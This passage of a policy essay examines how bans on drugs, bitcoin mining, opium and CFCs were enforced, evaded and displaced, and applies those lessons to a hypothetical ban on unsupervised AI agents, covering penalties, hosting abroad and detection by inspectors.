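According to Reuter's *Why Has US Drug Policy Changed So Little over 30 Years?* (2013), the number of people in US prisons and jails for drug offences rose from about 50,000 in 1980 to 500,000 in 2010. If dealers charge more when their risks rise, drugs should have become more expensive. Caulkins and Reuter compared imprisonment with drug prices over time, adjusting prices for inflation and purity (a gram of half-pure powder at $100 counts as $200 per pure gram). They think a cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. Heroin prices also fell substantially.

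Imprisoning more dealers need not raise the risk each one faces if the market grows even faster than the number of prisoners. But estimates based on rather weak data suggest that the number of chronic users of cocaine and heroin fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000. Basov, Jacobson and Miron (2001), in *Prohibition and the Market for Illegal Drugs*, also found that production and consumption stayed roughly flat over 25 years while prices more than halved.

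A trend in one country can't show what prices would have been with fewer prisoners. Caulkins and Reuter cite a 2004 study by Kuziemko and Levitt, who estimated that cocaine would have become even cheaper if punishment had not grown harsher. The extra prison terms may therefore have raised the price a little while stronger forces lowered it.

Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* and concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market. But they found little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further, even at the level of the trade that police target. The studies are few and have serious problems, so they could have missed a real effect.

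Replying in *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, Mejia (2014) stressed that researchers rarely find changes in enforcement that are independent of the drug market. If the police act because a market is growing, for example, enforcement can look useless even when it helps. Mejia also saw a conflict with studies in which tougher enforcement caused more violence. The usual explanation is that enforcement raises prices, which gives dealers more money to fight over.

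*Mandatory minimum sentencing policies and cocaine use in the U.S., 1985–2013* comes closer to a controlled comparison. In the late 1980s, a new US law treated a gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine in sentencing. Surveys of about 21,000 people before and after the change showed that powder use fell, as did misuse of prescription drugs, which these sentences did not cover. The estimated odds of using crack fell by 28%, but a drop of that size could have been due to chance. The study shows no sign that the harsher sentences worked better, though it can't rule out a modest effect. Such surveys also miss many of the heaviest users.

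*The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade* describes a laboratory experiment, in which researchers could set the level of enforcement themselves. Seizing sellers' profits barely changed how much they produced. Seizing the product cut the average number of units traded from 14.7 to 12.5 and raised the price by 6%, which supports the idea that sellers pass on the cost of seizures to buyers. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of prison, which researchers can't impose in a laboratory.

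### How much does prohibition itself add?

Earlier researchers estimated that cocaine's black-market price was 10 to 40 times its legal price and that heroin's was hundreds of times its legal price. Miron's estimates are much lower, at 2 to 4 times for cocaine and 6 to 19 times for heroin.

Many writers have compared the street price of drugs with the price of the crops they are made from. Cocaine sold for 262 times the value of its coca leaf, and heroin for 844 times the value of its opium. Miron found that legal goods can have similar ratios. An espresso cost 126 to 148 times as much as its raw coffee, and a beer in a bar cost 556 times as much as its barley. If legal cocaine were marked up like espresso, the ban would only double its price. If it were marked up like ground coffee in a supermarket, the ban would multiply its price by about 80. Miron leans towards the espresso comparison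 because cocaine, like espresso, is processed and sold in small amounts.

Miron's other method used the price of cocaine sold legally for medicine and research. It cost about as much as black-market cocaine, but the US had only one manufacturer, and regulators had found that US prices were several times those in Europe, where manufacturers competed. After adjusting for this, Miron estimated that the black-market price was four times the competitive one. Both methods depend on a guess about what a legal market would look like, but they show that the price of the crop is a poor baseline.

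Miron also accounted for the taxes that illegal sellers don't pay and the safety and employment rules they ignore. Together, these taxes and rules roughly double the price of a typical legal good, so part of what a ban adds to the price only replaces the costs that illegal sellers avoid.

### Why did drugs get cheaper?

Market growth may explain why prices fell in the early 1980s. If sales grow tenfold while police resources grow fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves. In our formula, p would drop from 0.2 to 0.1 and the price from 175 to 133. Smugglers were also learning from experience. But prices kept falling after the market had stopped growing and punishment had become much harsher, so there must be other reasons.

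Reuter suggests that sellers became willing to work for less. By the late 1980s, many frequent users were poor and had criminal records, and some sold drugs because they could earn little in other ways. Prison may have made this worse, because a former prisoner who can't find a lawful job may go back to dealing. Imprisonment can therefore increase the supply of dealers even as it raises their risks.

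The trade may also have become less violent. Pay for physical danger was the largest component of the price of cocaine in 1990, and violent crime fell across the US afterwards. People in the cocaine market were also getting older. The share of people entering treatment for cocaine who were under 30 fell from 40% in 1992 to 26% in 2006. Caulkins and Reuter find this explanation plausible but have little direct evidence for it.

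Some dealers may not respond to harsher sentences as they do in the model. They may not hear about a new law for some time, or may give little weight to a prison term that is uncertain and years away. Dealers who earn too little for the risk still take in more cash than they spend on drugs, so they can stay in business. Enforcement can also push the trade to become more efficient. Mejia mentions coca growers who spray their plants with molasses to keep herbicide off the leaves.

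Cheaper production in South America is a less likely cause. US cocaine prices have followed US heroin prices more closely than they have followed cocaine prices in Europe, which suggests that the main causes were inside the United States.

### Small markets and sudden shortages

Most of this evidence comes from large, established markets. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that enforcement works better against small ones, where buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other and a few arrests can remove much of the supply. LSD, for example, became scarce in the US around 2001 after a few key producers were imprisoned. The idea is hard to test because nobody collects data on markets that never form. In most models, a drug market that reaches a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size will keep growing on its own. Caulkins and Reuter know of no democracy that has turned an established mass market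 for a drug back into a small one.

Large markets sometimes have sudden shortages. In Australia the price of heroin tripled between 2000 and 2001, from $750 to $2,250 per pure gram, and overdoses fell by as much as 80%. The price was still twice its old level in 2003. Researchers disagree about whether the police caused the shortage.

*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that North America had a similar shortage of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate of US fentanyl deaths had fallen by more than a third. Bloomberg Law's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that tighter Chinese controls on the drug's ingredients were a likely cause. A writer at the Cato Institute accepts that a shortage may have contributed but gives more weight to safer habits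 among users and to naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Caulkins and Reuter think such shortages usually need a good deal of luck, so governments can't count on them.

A ban on AI agents would now face an established market, and might have been easier to enforce before companies began to sell them.

### How well does the model fit firms that sell AI work?

AI companies would probably respond to penalties more predictably than drug dealers do. They have lawyers and accountants who would quickly notice a heavier penalty and work out whether the business was still worth running. They also have assets a court can take. Becker and colleagues point out that many illegal sellers can't pay large fines, so the state has to imprison them at its own expense. A government could fine a large AI company instead, although someone who sold an agent's work from a home computer might be as hard to fine as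 a street dealer.

Demand may be more elastic too. Dependent heroin users have no good lawful substitute, but buyers of AI work could turn to lawful AI services supervised by people. If those services are nearly as good, a ban would reduce both the number of illegal agents and the money spent on them. Demand could still be inelastic where human approval is too slow, as in some kinds of financial trading. Illegal sellers would also save the wages of the supervisors that lawful services need, much as drug dealers save on taxes.

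The zero-profit assumption fits people who build agents from public models, because almost anyone can enter that business. It doesn't fit the few companies that train the strongest models, which may earn enough to keep selling despite a penalty that would drive a smaller seller out.

The model fits worst in its treatment of the risk of getting caught. The police can seize each gram of cocaine separately, but one agent can do a million jobs, and the risk falls on its operator. Suppose an operator wants $500,000 a year to accept that risk. This adds $500 to the price of each job if the agent does 1,000 jobs a year, but only 50 cents if it does a million. Pay for risk could therefore be a very small part of the price of illegal AI work, as it would be in a drug trade that had smugglers but no street dealers. Seizures would add almost nothing to the price because copying software is nearly free,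 and operators would have little violence to fear. A legislature could partly correct for this by making the penalty grow with the number of jobs or the operator's revenue.

If a firm uses the agent itself, there is no sale and no price to raise, so the expected penalty has to exceed what the firm gains by evading the ban. The spare-parts company in our earlier example would gain $0.9 million a year by breaking the ban. If inspectors had a 10% chance of catching it each year, the penalty would have to exceed $9 million to deter it. In the version where delay is costly, the company would gain $5.1 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $51 million. That is almost eleven years of the company's lawful profit and perhaps more than it owns. If it is more than the company owns, a fine alone would not deter it, and the law would have to threaten its managers with prison.

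## When supply is cut in one place, does it come back elsewhere or in another form?

When a government stops production in one place and buyers keep buying, the price rises and the next-cheapest producer enters the market. Criminologists call this displacement, and writers on drug policy often call it the balloon effect, because squeezing one side of a balloon pushes the air to the other.

Suppose country A can meet all the demand for a good at $100 a kilogram, country B at $120 and country C at $300. If A bans production, B takes over at $120, and with a demand elasticity of 0.5 people buy only 9% less. If B bans it as well, the price rises to $300 and people buy 42% less than they did at $100. The first ban achieves little because B is nearly as cheap as A. Caulkins and Reuter found that the source price of drugs is only a small part of what users pay, so even a much more expensive producer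 could fill the gap.

In *Squeezing the balloon?*, Friesendorf (2005) argues that production moves elsewhere only under certain conditions, so the balloon metaphor is too simple. For cocaine, those conditions were US pressure on some places and not others, a decentralised trade that adapted quickly, and weak police and armies in the states involved. More generally, displacement depends on how easily production can move and how many places will tolerate it.

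### Coca in the Andes

From the late 1980s until 2001, the United States sponsored a programme to stop the small planes that carried Peruvian coca products to Colombia. Bolivia also cut its coca crop sharply at the end of the 1990s. Colombian farmers planted more coca. The table uses UN figures from *Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)* (Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España). The second row was calculated by subtraction.

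| Hectares of coca | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 40,100 | 163,300 | 62,000 |
| Peru and Bolivia | 171,600 | 58,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | 211,700 | 221,300 | 158,000 |

In the 1990s, coca cultivation fell by 113,600 hectares in Peru and Bolivia and rose by 123,200 in Colombia, so the total hardly changed. In the next decade, Colombia acted against its own crop with American help, and cultivation there fell by 101,300 hectares. Cultivation in Peru and Bolivia rose by only 38,000 hectares, a little more than a third of Colombia's loss. But area is an imperfect measure of supply, because growers and processors can get more cocaine from each hectare. TalkingDrugs' *The Opium Balloon* notes that cocaine production reached a record high in 2023.

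A 2003 study by Moreno-Sánchez, Kraybill and Thompson, described by Raffo López and colleagues, measured how coca growing shifted between countries. It used data from 1987 to 2001 and allowed for the price of coca, the area eradicated in Colombia and the price of plantain, the main substitute crop. When the coca area in Peru and Bolivia fell by 1%, Colombia's rose by about 1%. At 1990 levels, that would be about 400 hectares more in Colombia for about 1,700 fewer in Peru and Bolivia.

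It is also hard to know how much of Colombia's growth was displacement, because coffee growers there were in crisis and needed another crop, and guerrillas and paramilitaries were taking over territory and financing themselves from cocaine. Raffo López and colleagues still conclude from their own model of all three countries that displacement took place.

In *Diffusion of crime control benefits*, Dávalos found the opposite pattern over shorter distances. Using annual data for 1,116 Colombian municipalities, Dávalos estimated that spraying coca from the air in one municipality also reduced coca growing in neighbouring ones, on average. Farmers there may have expected their own crops to be sprayed too. Coca growing could still have moved much further away, where farmers had less reason to expect spraying.

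### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Computers are easier to move than farms, and China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for moving them. Miners use specialised machines to compete at solving a puzzle by guessing, and the bitcoin network pays the winners in new coins. They can mine wherever electricity is cheap. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins each day however many machines take part, so when some miners shut down, the others earn more. Almost all the mining that a ban stops in one country should therefore reappear elsewhere.

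China had the largest share of the world's Bitcoin mining when its government ordered miners to stop in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the hashrate, the number of guesses that all the machines make per second, was zero in July and August. The United States then had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia, as Alper reports in *China's Global Bitcoin Hashrate Share Leaps up from Zero to Over 21%*.

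By September, the month the government extended its crackdown into a blanket ban, Chinese mining had recovered from zero to 30.47 billion billion guesses per second, according to Forkast. By January 2022 China had 21.11% of the world's hashrate, second to the United States with 37.84%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the recovery to covert mining.

Miners could hardly have built that much capacity in a month, so the figure of zero was probably wrong. Cambridge relies on location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their work and rewards. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, Chinese miners seem to have used foreign proxy servers to hide their locations until they thought it was safe to stop hiding. The August 2021 figures therefore made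 the ban look completely effective.

Bitcoin News reports that four years after the ban, the mining company Luxor estimated China's share of Bitcoin mining at 14.06%, third behind the United States and Russia. Luxor's methods may differ from Cambridge's, but its figure implies almost five times as much Chinese computing as in September 2021, because the whole network had grown. Mining continued even though the Chinese government has an unusual ability to watch its citizens and mining uses a great deal of electricity. Someone running a few AI agents would use much less electricity and be harder to notice.

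### From heroin to fentanyl

A ban can also change what people sell. Suppose a smuggler charges $20,000 to carry a kilogram of any drug. If a kilogram of heroin makes 20,000 doses, smuggling adds $1 to the cost of each dose. Fentanyl is about 50 times as strong, so a kilogram makes a million doses and smuggling adds 2 cents to each. Bans therefore favour compact, potent products. The American campaigner Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition" in 1986.

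Fentanyl seems to be a case of supply coming back in another form. US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold over 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, according to *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* Fentanyl makers don't need poppy fields, which governments can see and destroy.

But "law" is too strong a word. The United States had banned heroin for decades, and had been imprisoning far more dealers since the 1980s, before fentanyl replaced much of the heroin, so something else must explain the timing. Perhaps fentanyl's ingredients became easier to buy. Cannabis has also become stronger in places where it is legal. Dealers may also dilute drugs when they are scarce. Bloomberg Law reports that the 2023 shortage made street fentanyl weaker, and the purity of heroin fell in several markets after the Taliban banned opium. Smugglers may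 still prefer to carry the most concentrated product, even if dealers later dilute it.

AI developers have a similar reason to make their products compact. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek responded to limits on hardware by getting more out of the chips they had. If inspectors tried to find agents by looking for large amounts of computing, developers would benefit from making agents that needed less.

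### The Taliban's opium ban

The Taliban banned opium poppy in April 2022, when Afghanistan supplied about 80% of the world's illicit opium. The figures below are UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates, as reported in KabulNow (2026) and Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026).

| | Poppy (hectares) | Opium (tonnes) | Price per kilogram |
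|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before enforcement | 232,000 | 6,200 | under $100 before the ban |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $570 |
| 2026 | over 43,000 | just under 1,500 | $500 |

Few drug policies have cut production as much as the Taliban's opium ban. Poppy fields are visible in satellite images, but researchers still disagree about how cultivation changed in 2024. UNODC estimated that it rose by 19%, while the mapping company Alcis estimated that it fell by 67%. USIP's *Understanding the Implications of the Taliban's Opium Ban in Afghanistan* gives more weight to Alcis's estimate, because Alcis analysed images of all the country's farmland and UNODC's images covered only 18%. Both found that cultivation was far below its level before the ban.

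Farmers elsewhere have replaced only a small part of the poppy crop Afghanistan lost after the Taliban's ban. Alcis found more than 9,000 hectares of poppy in Balochistan, a Pakistani province on the Afghan border, according to IANS's *Poppy cultivation rises in Pakistan and Iran after Taliban's ban* (2026), or about 4% of the area Afghanistan lost between 2022 and 2025. *The return of the Golden Crescent?* (Mansfield, 2026) describes a new kind of operation in Iran, with large drip-irrigated plots where Afghan farmers play a significant part. Myanmar's crop also grew by 7,900 hectares in 2025, which *Myanmar* (Mishra, 2025) links to war and economic collapse in the country. Jelena Bjelica, who wrote a report on Afghan farmers growing poppy in Pakistan, told TalkingDrugs that the migration looked "patchy".

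Stockpiles from earlier harvests made up much of the shortfall and delayed the effect on heroin users. UNODC estimated that stocks could last until the end of 2026. In 12 markets that Afghanistan supplies, the price of pure heroin nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, from about $250 to almost $500 a gram. More expensive opium can't explain the increase by itself. A gram of heroin takes roughly ten grams of opium, so an extra $500 per kilogram of opium adds only about $5 to the cost of a gram of heroin. Most of the increase probably reflects scarcity. Mansfield is less convinced that Europe is running short of heroin and thinks that stocks, new fields abroad and more efficient processing have kept it supplied.

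In 2026 the ban began to weaken. Farmers hid small plots in cereal fields and walled compounds, or staggered their planting to avoid detection. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares, yet more than 43,000 remained. Higher prices gave farmers a strong reason to take the risk. At the 2026 price, that year's crop was worth about $750 million, while 6,200 tonnes at the old price would have brought in less than $620 million.

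Farmers also had few alternatives. Most had switched to wheat, which earns too little to support a family on a small farm. Larger landowners could live off their opium stocks, which the ban had made more valuable, but only until those ran out. In *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, Bjelica (2026) reports that farmers spoke of debt, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. UNODC thinks it is too early to tell whether the increase in cultivation will last, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026).

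### Was there a fentanyl shortage?

The other possible case of a real fall in supply is the North American fentanyl shortage of 2023. Traffickers don't publish sales figures, so Vangelov and colleagues combined US and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions among drug users. If supply fell in both countries at about the same time, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the source of the ingredients, than a change in American policing or treatment.

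The researchers say only that Chinese government action was "possibly" the cause. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues against giving a shortage most of the credit for the fall in deaths. Deaths may also have fallen because many of the people at highest risk had already died. Even a real shortage might therefore explain only part of the fall.

### What these governments controlled

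Afghanistan and China differed from the Andean countries in two ways that probably mattered. Most of the supply came from them, so traffickers couldn't quickly replace it from elsewhere, and their governments had more power over the producers. In Colombia, armed groups controlled much of the land where coca grew. The Taliban, by contrast, had won their war and ruled almost the whole country, and many farmers stopped planting before anyone came to destroy their crops. Resistance was strongest in the northeastern province of Badakhshan, where eradication had achieved little. Even there, USIP attributes the fall that Alcis measured in 2024 mainly to farmers' caution. Badakhshan has since become the centre of the revival.

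Even a strong state has to find producers before it can stop them. China's government can pressure chemical companies that have addresses, licences and lawful business to lose, but it failed to stop bitcoin miners, who could hide their machines and disguise their locations.

### Renting computers abroad

AI users can get around a ban by renting computers in another country. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia through a local telecoms company that had bought them. This regulatory arbitrage was apparently legal, unlike chip smuggling, because US rules barred the sale of those chips to China but did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting them elsewhere.

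Chatham House recommends checking who uses the most advanced AI systems through the cloud. It also warns that if countries make such rules separately, users will exploit the gaps between them.

Under an agent ban, a country that allowed agents could sell access to customers everywhere else. The online spare-parts company in our earlier example would make $1.7 million a year more with an agent than with a supervised service, before the $0.8 million cost of hiding it. Renting the agent openly from abroad would avoid that cost. A thousand such companies would gain up to $1.7 billion a year, or up to $5.9 billion if delay cost them as much as in our fast-moving market. The host country would collect part of this through rents, taxes and electricity sales, though competition from other hosts would reduce its share. It could also use agents for its own research. Most of the harm from a dangerous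 agent might fall on other countries, so the host would have less reason to be careful than the world as a whole.

A single host could also do far more to defeat a ban than Balochistan has done to replace Afghan opium, because it could serve distant customers almost instantly. Its main limit would be computing capacity. Large AI data centres take years to build and are hard to hide, and Chatham House notes that American and Chinese companies dominate the infrastructure. If both governments backed the ban, they could refuse to supply a host, but if either stayed out, it could become the largest host itself.

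The customers' own governments could also forbid them to use agents running abroad. But a company that sent its data to a foreign server and received decisions back might look much like one using a lawful AI service. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know what was running on the server.

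## Why did the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals mostly hold?

A ban in one country often pushes production into another. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had less trouble with this because every country eventually joined. The best known of these chemicals are CFCs, which once cooled refrigerators and cars and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. Leaked CFCs drift to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

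There was still a good deal of cheating. Smugglers ran a large trade in CFCs in the 1990s, and after 2012 somebody secretly made CFC-11, probably tens of thousands of tonnes a year.

### What the treaty requires

At first, governments agreed only to halve CFCs by 1998. As measured ozone loss worsened, they agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to the start of 1996. They kept a few exemptions, such as propellants for asthma inhalers. The stages gave companies time to develop substitutes.

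Poorer countries got a ten-year grace period and could make CFCs until 2010. The Multilateral Fund, which richer countries pay into, helps them with the cost of switching. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency's history of the illegal trade, describes how the fund paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years early. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, about half of it left over from earlier budgets.

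The treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could still make CFCs but couldn't sell them to members, and a non-member without factories lost its main suppliers. An agent ban could use similar rules against a country that hosted agents for foreign customers.

### Why the large producers accepted the ban

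A few chemical companies made most CFCs. In 1995, the US government allowed 150 million pounds of production, of which DuPont held 70 million. These companies could also make the replacements, mainly HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and HFCs, which do none. Both warm the climate, and governments later restricted them too. The car industry switched all its new cars to an HFC within about two years.

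Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from CFCs and could earn $45 million from substitutes. The ban costs it only $5 million a year, so that is all it would gain by evading the ban. Once it has built plants to make the substitute, it has a reason to want the ban enforced, because smuggled CFCs take away its customers.

DuPont behaved much like this. In the mid-1990s it noticed CFCs selling for less than it thought it would cost any lawful producer to make them. A DuPont specialist complained that the illegal trade was harming businesses that had invested in alternatives, and a federal prosecutor in Miami said that American industry supported the smuggling cases. The largest producers had become useful to enforcers because they knew what a lawful product should cost.

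### The smuggling of the 1990s

The substitutes worked well in new equipment, but machines built for CFCs couldn't use them. Owners of older cars and refrigerators had to find recycled CFCs, buy from old stocks or pay for new equipment, and many were willing to pay a high price for a refill.

In the United States, a tax made that price much higher. To speed up the switch, Congress taxed new CFCs at $1.37 a pound in 1990, rising to $5.35 in 1995. That year a 30-pound cylinder cost $70 in Europe and $242 in the United States, according to figures from the campaign group Ozone Action reported in the Roanoke Times. Duties and taxes came to almost $6 a pound, or nearly $180 a cylinder, enough to explain the whole difference. American CFCs cost about three and a half times as much as European ones, more than the doubling or tripling that Miron thought a tax could achieve without creating a black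 market.

Scarcity could also create a price gap. EIA reports that a dealer could buy CFC-12, the main refrigerant, for $2 a kilogram in China and sell it for $35 in the European Union by calling it recycled.

The exemption for recycled material was especially easy to abuse. From 1994 the US let companies import used CFCs without a quota, partly to encourage recycling. Since recycled CFC-12 is the same chemical as new CFC-12, a dealer could pass off new material as recycled with just a false certificate and perhaps a little added dirt. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British firm to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, although Russia was still making new CFCs and nobody there had a reason to recover old ones. Other smugglers declared that their cargo was passing through the US to Latin America, where CFCs were still legal, and then sold it in the US. One Florida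 shipping firm brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way, and a court sentenced its manager to five years in prison.

A German company called Taifun bought CFCs from China and told customers they came from German military stocks. A Belgian buyer became suspicious when the cylinders arrived with Chinese markings. Tests showed the contents were too pure to have come from old equipment, and the buyer told the authorities. If Taifun made $33 a kilogram on all 650 tonnes of CFCs it imported, it earned about $21 million before other costs. Its director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, about 1% of that sum.

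Nobody knows exactly how large the illegal trade in CFCs was. US authorities estimated that smugglers brought in between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994–95, while a joint estimate by industry and government put the flow of CFCs at about 18,000 tonnes a year, a quarter of what the law allowed. For Europe, Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports an estimate by a company with about a third of the market. The company worked out total sales from its own share, then subtracted everything that lawful production, stockpiles and recycling could have supplied. That left about 8,000 tonnes in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996. Other analysts thought the European black market was up to three times as large. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, published by the industry body EFCTC, gives a total of up to 38,000 tons a year in the mid-1990s, equal to 20% of the legal trade.

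### Why the smuggling faded

EIA attributes much of the ban's success to enforcement. The US set up a task force in 1995, and between 1998 and mid-2003 courts convicted 119 people of smuggling ozone-depleting chemicals and imposed a total of $40 million in fines and 76 years in prison. Officials seized only 900 tonnes in that time, which can't have reduced the supply by much. The threat of prison may have mattered more, because most of the people US customs had caught by 1995 worked in the lawful CFC business and had more to lose than a typical drug dealer.

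The European Union also planned to ban nearly all sale and use of CFCs, so dealers would no longer be able to justify their stocks by claiming the chemicals were recycled. In 1997, treaty members agreed to require licences for imports and exports. Demand was also bound to shrink as people scrapped their old equipment, whereas demand for drugs doesn't shrink in this way.

None of this worked quickly. In early 1999 the Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* still called CFC-12 one of the most intractable problems facing US customs. Some of the trade then moved to poorer countries as their own limits took effect. Smugglers took an estimated 880 tonnes into India between early 1999 and mid-2000, about 12% of a year's consumption. Much of it came through Nepal, often by handcart, because Nepal taxed CFC imports at 5% and India at 54%. In 2006 the UN Environment Programme estimated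 that up to 14,000 tonnes a year were reaching developing countries illegally. China was the main source, so closing its plants curbed the smuggling that customs officers had been unable to stop.

### How scientists noticed the new CFC-11

CFC-11 went mostly into insulating foam, which leaks the gas for decades. Emissions should have continued after production ended but shrunk each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration in the air fell steadily, by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. In 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline had since slowed to about 1.0 part per trillion a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

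Scientists can calculate the world's emissions from such readings because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total amount

The atmosphere held about 5.7 million tonnes of CFC-11 and destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by 46,000 tonnes in a year, factories and old foam must have added 54,000. If it fell by only 33,000, they must have added 67,000. These two emission figures match the estimates by Montzka and colleagues for 2002–2012 and 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes in annual emissions.

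The calculation can mislead if the atmosphere changes. CFC-11 breaks down mainly in the stratosphere, so if less of it gets there, the decline slows even when emissions stay the same. Montzka and colleagues tested this with detailed models of the atmosphere and concluded that the real increase might be as little as half their estimate. But atmospheric changes couldn't explain everything. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii had also begun to rise and fall with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause because the foam would have had to start releasing its gas about twice as fast as 15 years earlier, so the remaining explanation was unreported production.

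Scientists detected the rise about five years after it began. Montzka had discussed the uneven decline at scientific meetings in 2016, and the paper came out in May 2018. Much of the delay was probably unavoidable, since the weather could have caused a year or two of odd readings.

### From a concentration to a region

These readings came mostly from remote stations, where the air is too well mixed to show much about where a gas came from. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, the atmospheric scientist Matt Rigby and colleagues (2019) describe how they looked for the source using two stations closer to industry, one at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and one on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations recorded spikes when polluted air passed over, and the spikes had grown since 2013.

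The researchers used weather data to simulate how wind carries the gas from each region to the stations. Suppose the simulation shows that every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted by one province adds 2 parts per trillion to the reading at Gosan on a particular day. If that day's reading is 14 parts per trillion above the background, the province is emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year. Because the air crosses several provinces, the researchers compared readings under many winds and looked for the map of emissions that best fitted them.

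They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase, and nobody has located the source of the rest. The researchers wrote that they couldn't have located the main sources if these had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in an unmonitored region such as India or most of Africa.

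### Why foam makers cheated

Within two months of the 2018 paper, EIA investigators found a likely use for the gas when they obtained evidence that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. One seller estimated that CFC-11 made up 70% of China's market for gases used to make foam, though sellers may exaggerate how common an illegal product is to reassure buyers.

The legal substitute for CFC-11 was HCFC-141b. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* reports that CFC-11 was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper and made better foam. One factory kept a stock of HCFC-141b "just for show" when inspectors came, and illegal CFC-11 producers moved around to avoid inspections.

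Atmospheric scientists later inferred that secret production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year worldwide. If every buyer saved $150 a tonne, their combined savings were about $4 million to $15 million a year. This leaves out the value of better foam and the producers' own profits, but it is still very little for a violation large enough to detect in the global atmosphere. Foam makers apparently thought they had almost no chance of getting caught.

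The timing of the switch to CFC-11 probably had to do with the treaty itself. HCFCs also damage ozone, so the treaty phases them out too, and restrictions on their supply in China began in 2013. Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* reports EIA's estimate that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms could have switched to CFC-11 as HCFC-141b became scarcer and enforcement stayed lax. Newer substitutes existed, but some foam makers may not have wanted to use them. A seller quoted in Green Building Advisor's *China is alleged source of illegal blowing agent* complained that the makers of alternatives forced customers to buy other ingredients too. Companies that own a substitute may want a ban enforced, but the ban also lets them charge more, which makes cheating more attractive.

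### The decline, and what remained unexplained

China announced a crackdown. Chinese authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, according to the University of Bristol, where Rigby works. EIA says an industry association also called for a boycott of illegal gases. Two papers in 2021 then reported that emissions had fallen. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), published by NOAA, the US agency where Montzka works.

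| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The world figures are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes either way, though the changes between periods are more certain than the levels.

The cheating probably ended mainly because scientists exposed it and China then stopped it, but some of the evidence doesn't fit that explanation. Emissions of two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other usually a by-product, fell in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Production there may therefore have started to fall in 2017, before the scientists published anything. Chinese inspectors also found only tiny amounts of CFC-11 compared with what the atmospheric readings implied, so most of the producers may have shut down or hidden their equipment without getting caught. And eastern China accounted for only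 about 60% of the global fall in emissions, so violators elsewhere, whom nobody had located, seem to have cut back too. Some of them may have been in other parts of China, since EIA found users in provinces that the two stations can't observe well.

The return of emissions to their old level doesn't prove that all production stopped, because old foam should have been leaking less by 2019 than a decade earlier. NOAA put emissions that year at 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would expect without the illegal gas. A UN technical assessment implied a much larger excess, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Some of the excess comes from foam made during the violation, which will keep leaking for decades.

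### Gaps in 2026

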